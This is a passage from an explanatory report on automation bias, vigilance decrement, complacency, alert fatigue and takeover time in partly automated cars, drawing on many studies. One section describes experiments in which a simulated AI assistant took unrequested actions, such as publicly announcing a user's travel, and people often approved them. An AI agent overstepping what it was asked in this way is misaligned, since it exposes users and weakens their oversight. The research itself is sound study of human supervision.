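Inexperienced users are usually the easiest to mislead. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without the AI and 7 times with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times either way.

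*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern among trainee radiologists in a simulation of breast imaging. They chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of readings when the AI's risk estimate was right and in 67.3% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy dropped sharply among trainees early in their residency and held steady among advanced ones.

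But inexperienced users also gain the most from good advice. In the blood-disease study, the less experienced physicians improved until they no longer differed significantly from the specialists, who did not improve significantly. In the Madrid consultations, the doctors who were least accurate alone gained about 35 points from the assistant, while the most accurate showed no clear gain. A hospital that kept such tools from junior doctors would protect them from wrong advice but deprive their patients of the largest benefit from good advice.

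Experience does not make people safe from error. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI for spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, which suggests they had needed the help.

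Time pressure makes people lean harder on the tool. In the pathology experiment on tumour-cell estimates, the experts had a time limit for half of the images. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, have since analysed how far the AI's figure pulled the experts' estimates. A standard measure of this pull is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

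A weight of advice of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the expert adopted it completely. An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5.

Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model based on the same idea. They found that experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and more when time was short. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, but the experts' reliance isn't obviously too much, since averaging the two estimates is generally rational when the advice is sincere and independent. Experts with more experience, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

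The experiment's 7% rate of harmful reversals is within the 6% to 11% range found in earlier medical studies. That rate is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many in which the expert could not have been led from a right answer to a wrong one. This makes it look much milder than the CORA study's finding that physicians who had been right switched to CORA's wrong answers in a third of cases. As a share of all decisions, the 17 physicians' decisions reversed by CORA's errors come to about 2%. An expert witness could accurately quote either figure from the CORA study, and a jury would probably form a very different impression from each.

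### When the tool is usually right

Most of these experiments gave people far more wrong advice than a good tool would. We need trials in ordinary practice to find out what happens with realistic advice. The largest such trial is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported reading of their mammograms or the standard reading by two radiologists.

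Its full results appeared in January 2026. AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. In the earlier analyses that Sánchez reviews, AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were slightly less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but the difference could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

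MASAI does not contradict Dratsch's experiment. Radiologists in the trial may well have made some errors by following the AI, and the overall results would not reveal this. Those results do show that the benefit outweighed any harm this caused, at least in the number of cancers found. A patient whose cancer was missed could therefore not argue from Dratsch's figures alone that using AI support at all was careless.

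Doctors can also fail to benefit from a tool that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and physicians using conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had it were missing or rejecting a good deal of useful advice.

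Results since then have been mixed. In a trial of 58 physicians described by LUMS, a university in Pakistan, those using GPT-4o scored 71% and those using conventional resources scored 43%. But Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone. It attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, to override an algorithm's advice even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate.

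### A worked example

How can relying on a tool be a good idea when people are so bad at rejecting its errors? A made-up example shows how the numbers fit together. Suppose that a professional is right 85% of the time alone, 97% of the time with right advice and 25% of the time with wrong advice. If the tool is right in a share r of cases, the professional's aided accuracy is

A = 0.97r + 0.25(1 − r)

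For a tool that is right 95% of the time, this gives 0.9215 + 0.0125 = 0.934, or 93.4%. That is well above 85%, even though the professional accepts three-quarters of the wrong advice.

The break-even point is the tool accuracy at which A equals 0.85. Solving for r gives 0.60/0.72, or about 83%. Below that, the professional would do better without the tool. This is slightly lower than the professional's own 85% because a user who rejects some of the wrong advice can gain a little even from a tool slightly less accurate than they are.

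The results look different if we count only the errors. The table shows how many there would be in 2,000 cases, assuming that the professional alone is equally accurate on the cases the tool gets right and those it gets wrong.

| | Tool right (1,900 cases) | Tool wrong (100 cases) | All 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors when working alone | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Errors when using the tool | 57 | 75 | 132 |

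Using the tool more than halves the number of errors, but in 75 of the remaining 132 (57%), the professional followed wrong advice. Someone injured in one of those cases can correctly say that the professional would probably have got it right alone. In court, the professional looks like a competent person who stopped thinking because a computer had given an answer. The 228 people whom the tool spared from an error will never sue, and most won't know that it helped them.

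So relying on the tool can be sound as a policy and still look careless in a case where the advice was wrong. But if the professional had a specific reason to doubt the advice, like the loan officer who knew that the tool's data underrepresented gig workers, a 95% average is a poor defense. A professional who rejected half of the wrong advice instead of a quarter would make 107 errors instead of 132. Whether the law should require this depends on how burdensome the extra checking would be.

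The assumption behind the table probably exaggerates the harm from wrong advice. Cases that a tool gets wrong are often hard for people too. In the CORA study, physicians working alone were right on 73% of the questions that CORA got right and only 52% of those it got wrong. If our professional working alone would have been right on half of the tool's 100 failures, 50 of the 75 errors would have happened without the tool.

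### Skill loss

The example also assumes that the professional's own ability is fixed, but people may lose skills they no longer practise. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, AI that pointed out suspicious growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a 2025 study, doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies performed without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI had become routine in their work.

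This study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may also have changed, such as the mix of patients. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing, not an established effect. The study also measured how well doctors found growths on their own, which is not quite the same as how well they would notice that the AI was wrong.

Liu and colleagues distinguish this deskilling from "never-skilling", in which trainees use AI so early that they never learn to do the task themselves. A trainee who has always asked a language model for the possible causes of breathlessness may never learn to tell a heart problem from a lung problem. Never-skilling would be harder to detect with a before-and-after study, because there is no earlier level of skill to compare with.

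In the worked example, if skill loss cut the professional's unaided accuracy from 85% to 80%, the break-even point would drop from 83% to about 76%. A mediocre tool would become worth using only because its user had got worse. If the professional also became less able to spot wrong advice, and was right in 10% of those cases instead of 25%, aided accuracy would slip from 93.4% to 92.7%. An employer that tracked only aided accuracy might well put that drop down to chance.

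## Why monitoring fails: vigilance decrement, complacency and alert fatigue

In most of those experiments, people had to decide whether to accept an answer in front of them. Someone supervising a tool instead mostly waits, sometimes for hours, for a fault that may never come, and a moment of inattention does harm only if the fault comes at that moment.

People fail at monitoring in three ways that are easy to confuse. The vigilance decrement is a decline in people's ability to notice rare events the longer they watch, and it can occur without any automation. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes call for, and it usually develops when the system rarely causes trouble. Alert fatigue is ignoring a system's warnings because most of the earlier ones were false or unimportant, and it usually develops when the system interrupts too often. The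 remedies can conflict, because adding warnings to keep people alert may teach them to ignore warnings.

### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why British radar operators missed signals towards the end of a watch. He built a blank clock face with a pointer that jumped forward about once a second. At irregular intervals, around twelve times in half an hour, the pointer made a double jump. For two hours, participants had to press a button whenever they saw one. Their detection rate fell by 10 to 15% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the session.

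*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research since then, reports that Mackworth found the same decline when people listened for sounds. He also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or information about how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This makes it harder for a court to treat sustained alertness as a skill that users can summon when told to.

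The decline can also come much faster than it did on Mackworth's clock. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a task in which people watch a series of images and respond to the one in ten that stays on screen for 1,120 milliseconds instead of the usual 800. Their performance starts to drop within three minutes.

### Failing to see a signal and declining to report it

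An observer's detection rate can fall because they have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or because they have become more reluctant to report a signal when in doubt. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence for a signal, that non-signals sometimes look like signals by chance, and that the observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion.

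To apply the theory, researchers need two rates. The hit rate H is the share of signals that the observer reports, and the false alarm rate F is the share of non-signals that the observer wrongly reports as signals. From these they calculate

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64. The observer's sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and the position of the criterion is c. A higher c means the observer is more reluctant to report a signal.

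A hypothetical airport screener starts a shift catching 90% of prohibited items and wrongly stopping 5% of harmless bags. The table shows two ways the shift might continue.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Later, if sensitivity falls | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Later, if reluctance grows | 0.80 | 0.02 | 2.90 | 0.61 |

In the second row, the screener misses three times as many items as before and stops the same number of harmless bags, which is a real loss of sensitivity. The screener still demands as much evidence before stopping a bag, but c rises because it measures the criterion from the midpoint between typical signals and typical non-signals. As the two become harder to tell apart, that midpoint moves closer to the non-signals, leaving the unchanged criterion further above it.

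In the third row, sensitivity has hardly changed. The screener has mostly become less willing to stop a bag, and so misses twice as many prohibited items but delays fewer innocent travellers. A manager could undo most of the decline by telling this screener to stop more bags. The same instruction to the screener in the second row would recover some of the missed items, but only by causing more false alarms.

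Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether observers typically become less sensitive to signals during a watch or more reluctant to report them. Klein and Feltmate recount that Broadbent and Gregory concluded that year that reluctance grows, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity falls. Parasuraman later tried to reconcile such results by proposing that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them.

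Thomson and colleagues have since argued that many of these losses are measurement artefacts. In a typical modern task, people raise almost no false alarms even at the start. As they become more reluctant to respond, their false alarm rate can hardly fall, so the formula attributes the whole drop in hits to lost sensitivity. To test this, the researchers asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals and, for one group, included the names of other animals as lures. When they compared only the responses to targets and lures, the apparent loss of sensitivity vanished, but the growing reluctance remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts are common, but think that dismissing all losses of sensitivity goes too far.

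A simpler possibility is that the observer also stops looking for a while. Suppose that the screener is as good as ever but spends a fifth of the shift daydreaming and reports nothing during that time. The hit rate falls to 0.72 and the false alarm rate to 0.04, which gives a d′ of 2.33 and a c of 0.58. The screener now appears less sensitive and more reluctant to report a target, although neither has changed while the screener is looking. Klein and Feltmate mention a reanalysis of one large data set in which evidence for such lapses replaced the evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

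A jury would probably be harder on a screener who daydreamed than on one who watched the screen throughout but could no longer tell a knife from an umbrella. But a record of missed items would not show which kind of screener the jury was judging, and even a record of false alarms might not.

### Overload and underload

Early researchers mostly blamed the difficulty of watching a clock on underload. They argued that monitoring is monotonous, so the observer's arousal drops and the mind wanders. Others have since blamed overload, arguing that sustained attention is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than the observer can restore it. People doing vigilance tasks do show raised levels of stress hormones, which one would not expect if they were merely bored.

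In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, performance declined much less in people who had a 30-second interruption every five minutes than in people who had none. Thirty seconds seems short for restoring an exhausted resource but long enough to bring a wandering mind back to the task. But in some tasks, losses of sensitivity tend to be larger when events come faster, which looks more like overload. Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to cover everything, and think that several causes often operate together.

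If the problem is overload, employers should take tasks away from the person who monitors. If it is underload, adding tasks might work better, but research on complacency shows that extra tasks carry their own risk.

### Rare targets

The better an AI tool is, the fewer errors its supervisor has to find, and people are worse at finding things that are rare. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. People who were shown few larger disks reported a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Over the session, people became more reluctant to report larger disks, especially when these were rare, but their ability to tell them from the other disks stayed about the same.

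One explanation is probability matching, the tendency to report signals about as often as they occur. Participants usually begin by expecting too many signals, then adjust downwards as they learn how rare they are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that found strong support for this idea. If it is right, part of the vigilance decrement comes from learning rather than fatigue. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, another 2025 review, describes a related view, that observers become more cautious about reporting signals because of their motivation and the effort they are willing to make.

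It is sensible to want more evidence for a rare event than for a common one, but the right amount also depends on the stakes. If correct decisions cost nothing, the theory's rule for keeping the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible is to report a signal when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a signal as from a non-signal, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

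and p is the share of events that are signals. If one event in 100 is a signal and both mistakes cost the same, β is 99, and the observer should report only on overwhelming evidence. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, β is about 0.1, and the observer should report even when the evidence is several times likelier to be harmless. A person who adapts to the rarity of failures and forgets what a failure would cost will therefore report far too little.

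### How far the laboratory results carry over

Klein and Feltmate warn against applying these results directly to real work. Laboratory signals are usually faint and brief, and Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline at all when the signal lasts. A drug warning stays on the screen until the doctor deals with it, and a stopped car stays in the lane, though the driver may have only seconds before impact. To get usable estimates of sensitivity, experimenters also design tasks that provoke false alarms or ask people how confident they are after every event, which few jobs do. Some experiments with trained pilots and baggage screeners have found a much smaller decrement, or none.

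Some of these differences work against the worker. The classic experiments presented about 30 signals an hour, whereas someone supervising a good tool may not see a serious failure for months, and the disk experiment suggests that such rarity makes people more reluctant to react. An expert witness who cited Mackworth to excuse a lapse would have to show that the job, like his clock test, required a long, unbroken watch for faint, brief signals with no feedback.

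### Complacency

People in vigilance experiments usually have nothing to do except monitor, but workplaces often automate a task to free someone for other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how people monitor automation while doing other tasks. They had 40 people work through four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

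After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught the malfunctions very efficiently in both conditions. So people could do the monitoring, but they gave it too little attention when they had other work. This is almost the reverse of Mackworth's result, where people got worse even though they had nothing else to attend to. *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, lists workload among the factors that affect monitoring, along with the automation's reliability, its consistency and how noticeable its status indicators are.

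Critics can object that there is nothing wrong with checking a reliable system rarely. Attention is scarce, and somebody who keeps looking at a gauge that is always normal is neglecting something else. A simple model shows how far this objection goes. Suppose that each check costs k, that the system fails λ times an hour, and that an unnoticed failure does harm worth h for every hour that it lasts. Someone who checks every T hours will discover a failure after T/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is

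k/T + λhT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2k / λh)

If a check costs ten cents of the operator's time, the system fails once in 100 hours, and an unnoticed failure costs 8,000 dollars an hour, the operator should check every three minutes. If the system failed only once in 10,000 hours, every half hour would be enough. A system that is a hundred times more reliable therefore needs only a tenth as many checks, and an operator who checks it that rarely will miss some failures for up to half an hour without having been complacent.

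This is the Hand formula applied to a schedule of checks, so missed failures alone don't prove complacency. The objection is weaker for the flight simulation. Some participants in the constant-reliability group had a routine that was always poor, and it is hard to see how they could justify checking it less often than people whose routine was poor only half the time.

The model also assumes that harm builds up gradually, as it might with a drug pump that runs slightly too fast. When a failure does all its harm within two seconds, checking every three minutes, or even every minute, is nearly useless, so the person has to either watch continuously or rely on the system entirely.

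People do not always choose how often they check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study based on users' own accounts of working with AI, found that they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the tool, much as the rational account predicts. But the same users also described lapses that they had not noticed at the time, and so could hardly have chosen. Some had kept prompting the AI and approving its actions without thinking about the content, and looked only at whether the final result worked.

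### Alert fatigue

Designers often try to solve the monitoring problem by having the system alert people when their attention is needed. This works only if most alerts are worth answering, which is surprisingly hard to achieve when the danger is rare.

Imagine a program that screens prescriptions, 1% of which are dangerous. It flags 90% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity, in the medical sense) and correctly passes 90% of the safe ones (its specificity). In 10,000 prescriptions, 100 are dangerous, and the program flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. The share of alerts that are true is therefore

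90 / (90 + 990) = 0.083

or about 8%. A doctor who uses this program will find that eleven alerts out of twelve are false, although the maker can honestly advertise 90% accuracy.

Catching more of the dangerous prescriptions would hardly change this. If sensitivity rose to 99%, the share of true alerts would still be only 9%. Increasing specificity to 99% would raise that share to 48%, because false alerts come from the far more numerous safe prescriptions. According to *Humans and Automation*, designers commonly make the mistake of setting an alarm without considering how rare the danger is, and people then neglect the alarm because it is usually wrong.

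The invented program resembles real ones. *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (Ridgely and Greenberg, 2012) cites a study in which clinicians, asked on the spot, called only one in nine drug alerts helpful. Doctors accordingly override most alerts and go ahead with the order. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (2025), O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drugs that may interact badly and estimated the overall override rate at 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

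A perfect doctor using the invented program would override 92% of its alerts, so an override rate of 80% doesn't by itself show that doctors are making mistakes. Studies differ widely on how many overrides are mistaken. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. A 2020 review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found a similar spread, which depended partly on the type of alert. For drug interaction alerts, reviewers judged between 0% and 95% of overrides appropriate.

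In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study of primary care, reviewers judged 158 of 496 alert overrides (32%) inappropriate. In 45 of these, the drugs together could have caused a sharp fall in blood pressure, and in 34 they could have caused serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much of the brain chemical serotonin. These were risks, and the number of patients actually harmed may be much smaller. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at clinical outcomes.

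A doctor who wrongly overrides an alert is not necessarily fatigued. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that said how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. Researchers commonly use the override rate as a proxy for fatigue. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue should lead doctors to override all kinds of alert at similarly high rates. If doctors wrongly override one kind but heed others, they may have misjudged that danger, and reducing the number of alerts would not correct this. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

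Doctors can be selective about which alerts they dismiss. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts that appeared when a patient's genes made common anti-inflammatory painkillers riskier. Doctors overrode 37% of them, less than half the usual rate for drug interaction alerts. The override rate was 4% in emergency medicine and 52% in family and internal medicine. Nearly all the overrides, 845 of 882, concerned patients who had already taken such a drug, so the doctors may have reasoned, perhaps wrongly, that the patient tolerated it.

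Habit is still a danger. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study, describes how overriding alerts can become automatic, so that clinicians also miss the true ones. In the invented example, a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right eleven times out of twelve but would let through all 90 of the dangerous prescriptions that the program had flagged.

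Reading all 1,080 alerts at ten seconds each would take three hours, or two minutes for every dangerous prescription found. Under the Hand formula that is a small burden, which would suggest that dismissing such alerts is careless. But this estimate includes only the doctor's time, and it is harder to read the thousandth alert as carefully as the first than to find the three hours.

### The record of ignored warnings

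Alert fatigue also creates a legal problem for doctors. In *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, Greenberg and Ridgely (2011) warned that too many warnings may increase a doctor's malpractice risk. In a longer 2012 article, they explain that the software keeps an audit trail of each warning and the doctor's response. If the system warns too often, doctors cannot attend to every warning, and the audit trail becomes evidence that they ignored some. Ridgely and Greenberg call this a "Catch-22" and say that such a system may be worse for a doctor than none.

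They argue that the software makes a doctor's legal position worse only if it raises the standard of care or captures evidence of negligence that the patient's lawyer would not otherwise have, because a doctor who overlooks a drug interaction without any software has made the same mistake. The audit trail captures such evidence. It can prove that a warning was on the screen at the time, when the two sides might otherwise have disputed what the doctor ought to have known.

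Software vendors' fear of liability makes alert fatigue worse. According to Ridgely and Greenberg, vendors' lawyers advised them that leaving a drug interaction off the list could lead to a lawsuit, so the vendors warned about almost everything. Some also used contracts to stop hospitals from changing the severity of the software's warnings. This protected vendors against claims that they had failed to warn, but left doctors to explain why they hadn't heeded a warning. Ridgely and Greenberg wanted the profession to agree on a shorter list of clinically significant interactions. Doctors who relied on it would face little extra legal risk from an interaction it omitted, because the list would probably become part of the standard of care.

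When they wrote, there was almost no case law on this, so they were predicting what courts would do. Lawyers who advise doctors still take the danger seriously. Relias Media's *Did you override an EMR's alert?* (an EMR is an electronic medical record) tells doctors to expect a trial question like "isn't it true that your computer record warned you?" The best answer is that the doctor saw the warning and judged the risk trivial, supported by a note made at the time. Relias Media's *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?*, written for emergency physicians (EPs), adds that the defence can argue that safety prompts are not mandatory and do not set the standard of care.

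In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors typed an explanation for only 18 of the 496 alert overrides. They mostly picked a reason from a menu, and in 44% of cases it was "will monitor as recommended". If no monitoring followed, that entry could hurt the doctor more in court than leaving the reason blank.

Other evidence suggests that doctors are better off with alerts than without. Zuccotti, Maloney and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing risk with clinical decision support*, studied closed malpractice claims and concluded that decision support might have prevented more than half of the events behind them. That estimate assumes the doctors would have heeded the alerts, which is in doubt. In the article *Did EP decide not to follow recommendation of computer decision aid*, the Harvard physician David Bates says emergency doctors are generally in a better position in malpractice cases when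 they have decision aids. Sittig says in the same article that a record of the doctor's reasoning makes a wrong decision look like an error of judgment instead of carelessness.

Both sides may be right. Good alerts prevent injuries and the lawsuits that follow, but a system that issues many bad alerts prevents few injuries and leaves a record that is damaging in lawsuits over the others.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

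AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages or spending money. Many ask the user for permission before they act, which creates a similar stream of interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Like the override rate, this figure does not by itself show inattention, because most of the commands are probably harmless and deserve approval. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits, so they are not indifferent to everything it proposes.

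Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose in the test environment. Even so, a 5% refusal rate is very low for a command that was meant to look dangerous. Which failure the test captured is less clear. The decline over the session looks like a vigilance decrement, the dangerous command was a rare target, and the dozens of harmless requests before it were the kind of experience that produces alert fatigue. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so readers cannot tell from the published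 numbers whether the testers had stopped noticing danger or had become reluctant to interrupt the work.

People did much better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of those seven. They also distinguished between them, with 88% approving an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% letting the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling.

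Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, written in plain language that stated the data, recipient or amount involved. More than a third of the requests were for unwanted actions, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a long run of safe ones.

Yan's results also raise doubts about asking less often, the obvious cure for alert fatigue. Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then faced about 11 requests instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unwanted actions that came up for a decision. The smaller number of requests did not make these participants more careful. However, this does not show that setting rules makes people lax, because the rules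 determined which requests each person saw, and Yan added some participants to this group after the initial random assignment.

Approvals are also ambiguous evidence of what the user was thinking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that someone who keeps approving requests may be acting from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work, rather than from growing trust in the agent. Users' own reports may not be much more reliable. Yan's participants reported a high degree of control under every arrangement, including the one in which they let the most unwanted actions through.

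## Supervising a partly automated car: attention and takeover time

An AI agent shows its user a request when there is something to decide, but a partly automated car often gives its driver no such prompt, because it can only warn about hazards its sensors have recognised. The driver in San Antonio recalled no warning about the stopped Honda. To avoid it, he would have had to notice it unprompted and take control of a car he had not been steering.

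### The out-of-the-loop problem

A driver who is steering has to keep looking at the road, so they usually know roughly where the other vehicles are and what they are doing. A driver who is only supervising can lose track of this, often with no consequences for hundreds of miles. Researchers call this being out of the loop. When drivers in this state need to take over, they have to work out what is happening before they can act safely, and may have only seconds to do both.

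Drivers look at the road much less when the car is driving itself. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road during automated driving, compared with 75.4% when they drove themselves. Having other tasks to do is only part of the reason. The 34 participants in Cai and colleagues' own simulator study had no other task, but during automated driving they still looked for long periods at a tablet with information about the journey. The simulated car was at Level 3, where drivers are allowed to look away, so the study does not show that Level 2 drivers neglect their duty.

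Taking control involves five steps, which partly overlap:

1. Notice that something needs attention, either from an alert or from a cue such as brake lights.
2. Look at the road and find the hazard.
3. Understand what it is doing, for example that the car ahead is stationary and not just slow.
4. Choose whether to brake, steer or leave the matter to the system.
5. Act firmly enough to remove the danger.

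An alert mostly helps with the first step. In Pipkorn's experiment, a takeover request temporarily drew up to 40% of drivers' gaze to the instruments, where they would not find the hazard. Seeing the hazard may not be enough either. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues on drivers who saw a hazard coming but expected the automation to respond to it. The San Antonio driver, who told police "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," seems to have got no further than the second step.

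### How long a takeover takes

Most research on takeover time concerns Level 3 cars, where it is measured from the system's request to take over. Researchers disagree about the end point. Some use the moment the driver's hands are back on the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, uses the driver's first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal by more than 10%. The review notes that the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly varies between situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. We can therefore infer little from it about whether the driver has understood the traffic.

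The review cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers of real cars reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not apply directly to the road.

An average also obscures the slow drivers, because takeover times are skewed to the right. Most drivers are fairly quick, but some need far longer. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite a study in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. If a car allowed every driver only the average time, many would not have enough.

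Heavier traffic makes takeovers slower because the driver has more to take in. The table gives average takeover times in seconds from a 2016 study by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review.

| Traffic | Younger drivers, no other task | Younger drivers, on the phone | Older drivers, no other task | Older drivers, on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
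| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| Heavy | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Going from light to heavy traffic added almost a second to takeover time in every group. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds, and in one case the drivers on the phone were slightly faster. But a conversation leaves the eyes free, so these figures probably understate the delay from texting. In another study, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds and older drivers took 4.33, even in light traffic. Times in Körber's study also varied between drivers at least as much as they did with traffic, with standard deviations of about a second or more.

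Drivers who get more warning tend to take longer to take over. In a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues, the average takeover time was 2.10 seconds with five seconds' warning and 2.89 seconds with seven. The extra time usually helps, because drivers who have it tend to take over more smoothly and have fewer accidents. A fast takeover may just mean that the driver panicked. Too much warning can make things worse, though, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

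Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds' warning before they must take over, but several researchers doubt that this is enough. Liang and colleagues compared recommended warning times with measured takeover times. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to make their first deliberate input, and the recommended warning left another 6 seconds after that, so drivers need most of the time after their first reaction.

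At 120 km/h, about the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, a car covers 33.3 metres every second. The times above then become these distances:

| Time | Source of the figure | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s | Average in the manufacturers' reports | 38 m |
| 2.72 s | Average across published studies | 91 m |
| 7 s | Common warning time in experiments | 233 m |
| 8.65 s | Average takeover time plus the recommended margin | 288 m |
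| 19.79 s | Slowest average in any one study | 660 m |

None of these distances includes braking. The NTSB assumes that a car like the Mach-E can brake at 1 g on a dry, level road, after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up force. The car would need about 63 metres to stop from 120 km/h. A driver with the average takeover time would therefore need a total of 91 + 63 = 154 metres.

These figures apply only loosely to Level 2 because they are timed from a takeover request, which Level 2 drivers do not get. A Level 2 driver who is looking elsewhere may take several seconds to notice a problem. But one who is watching the road, as the rules require, may respond faster than a Level 3 driver who has been reading.

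### Takeovers on ordinary roads

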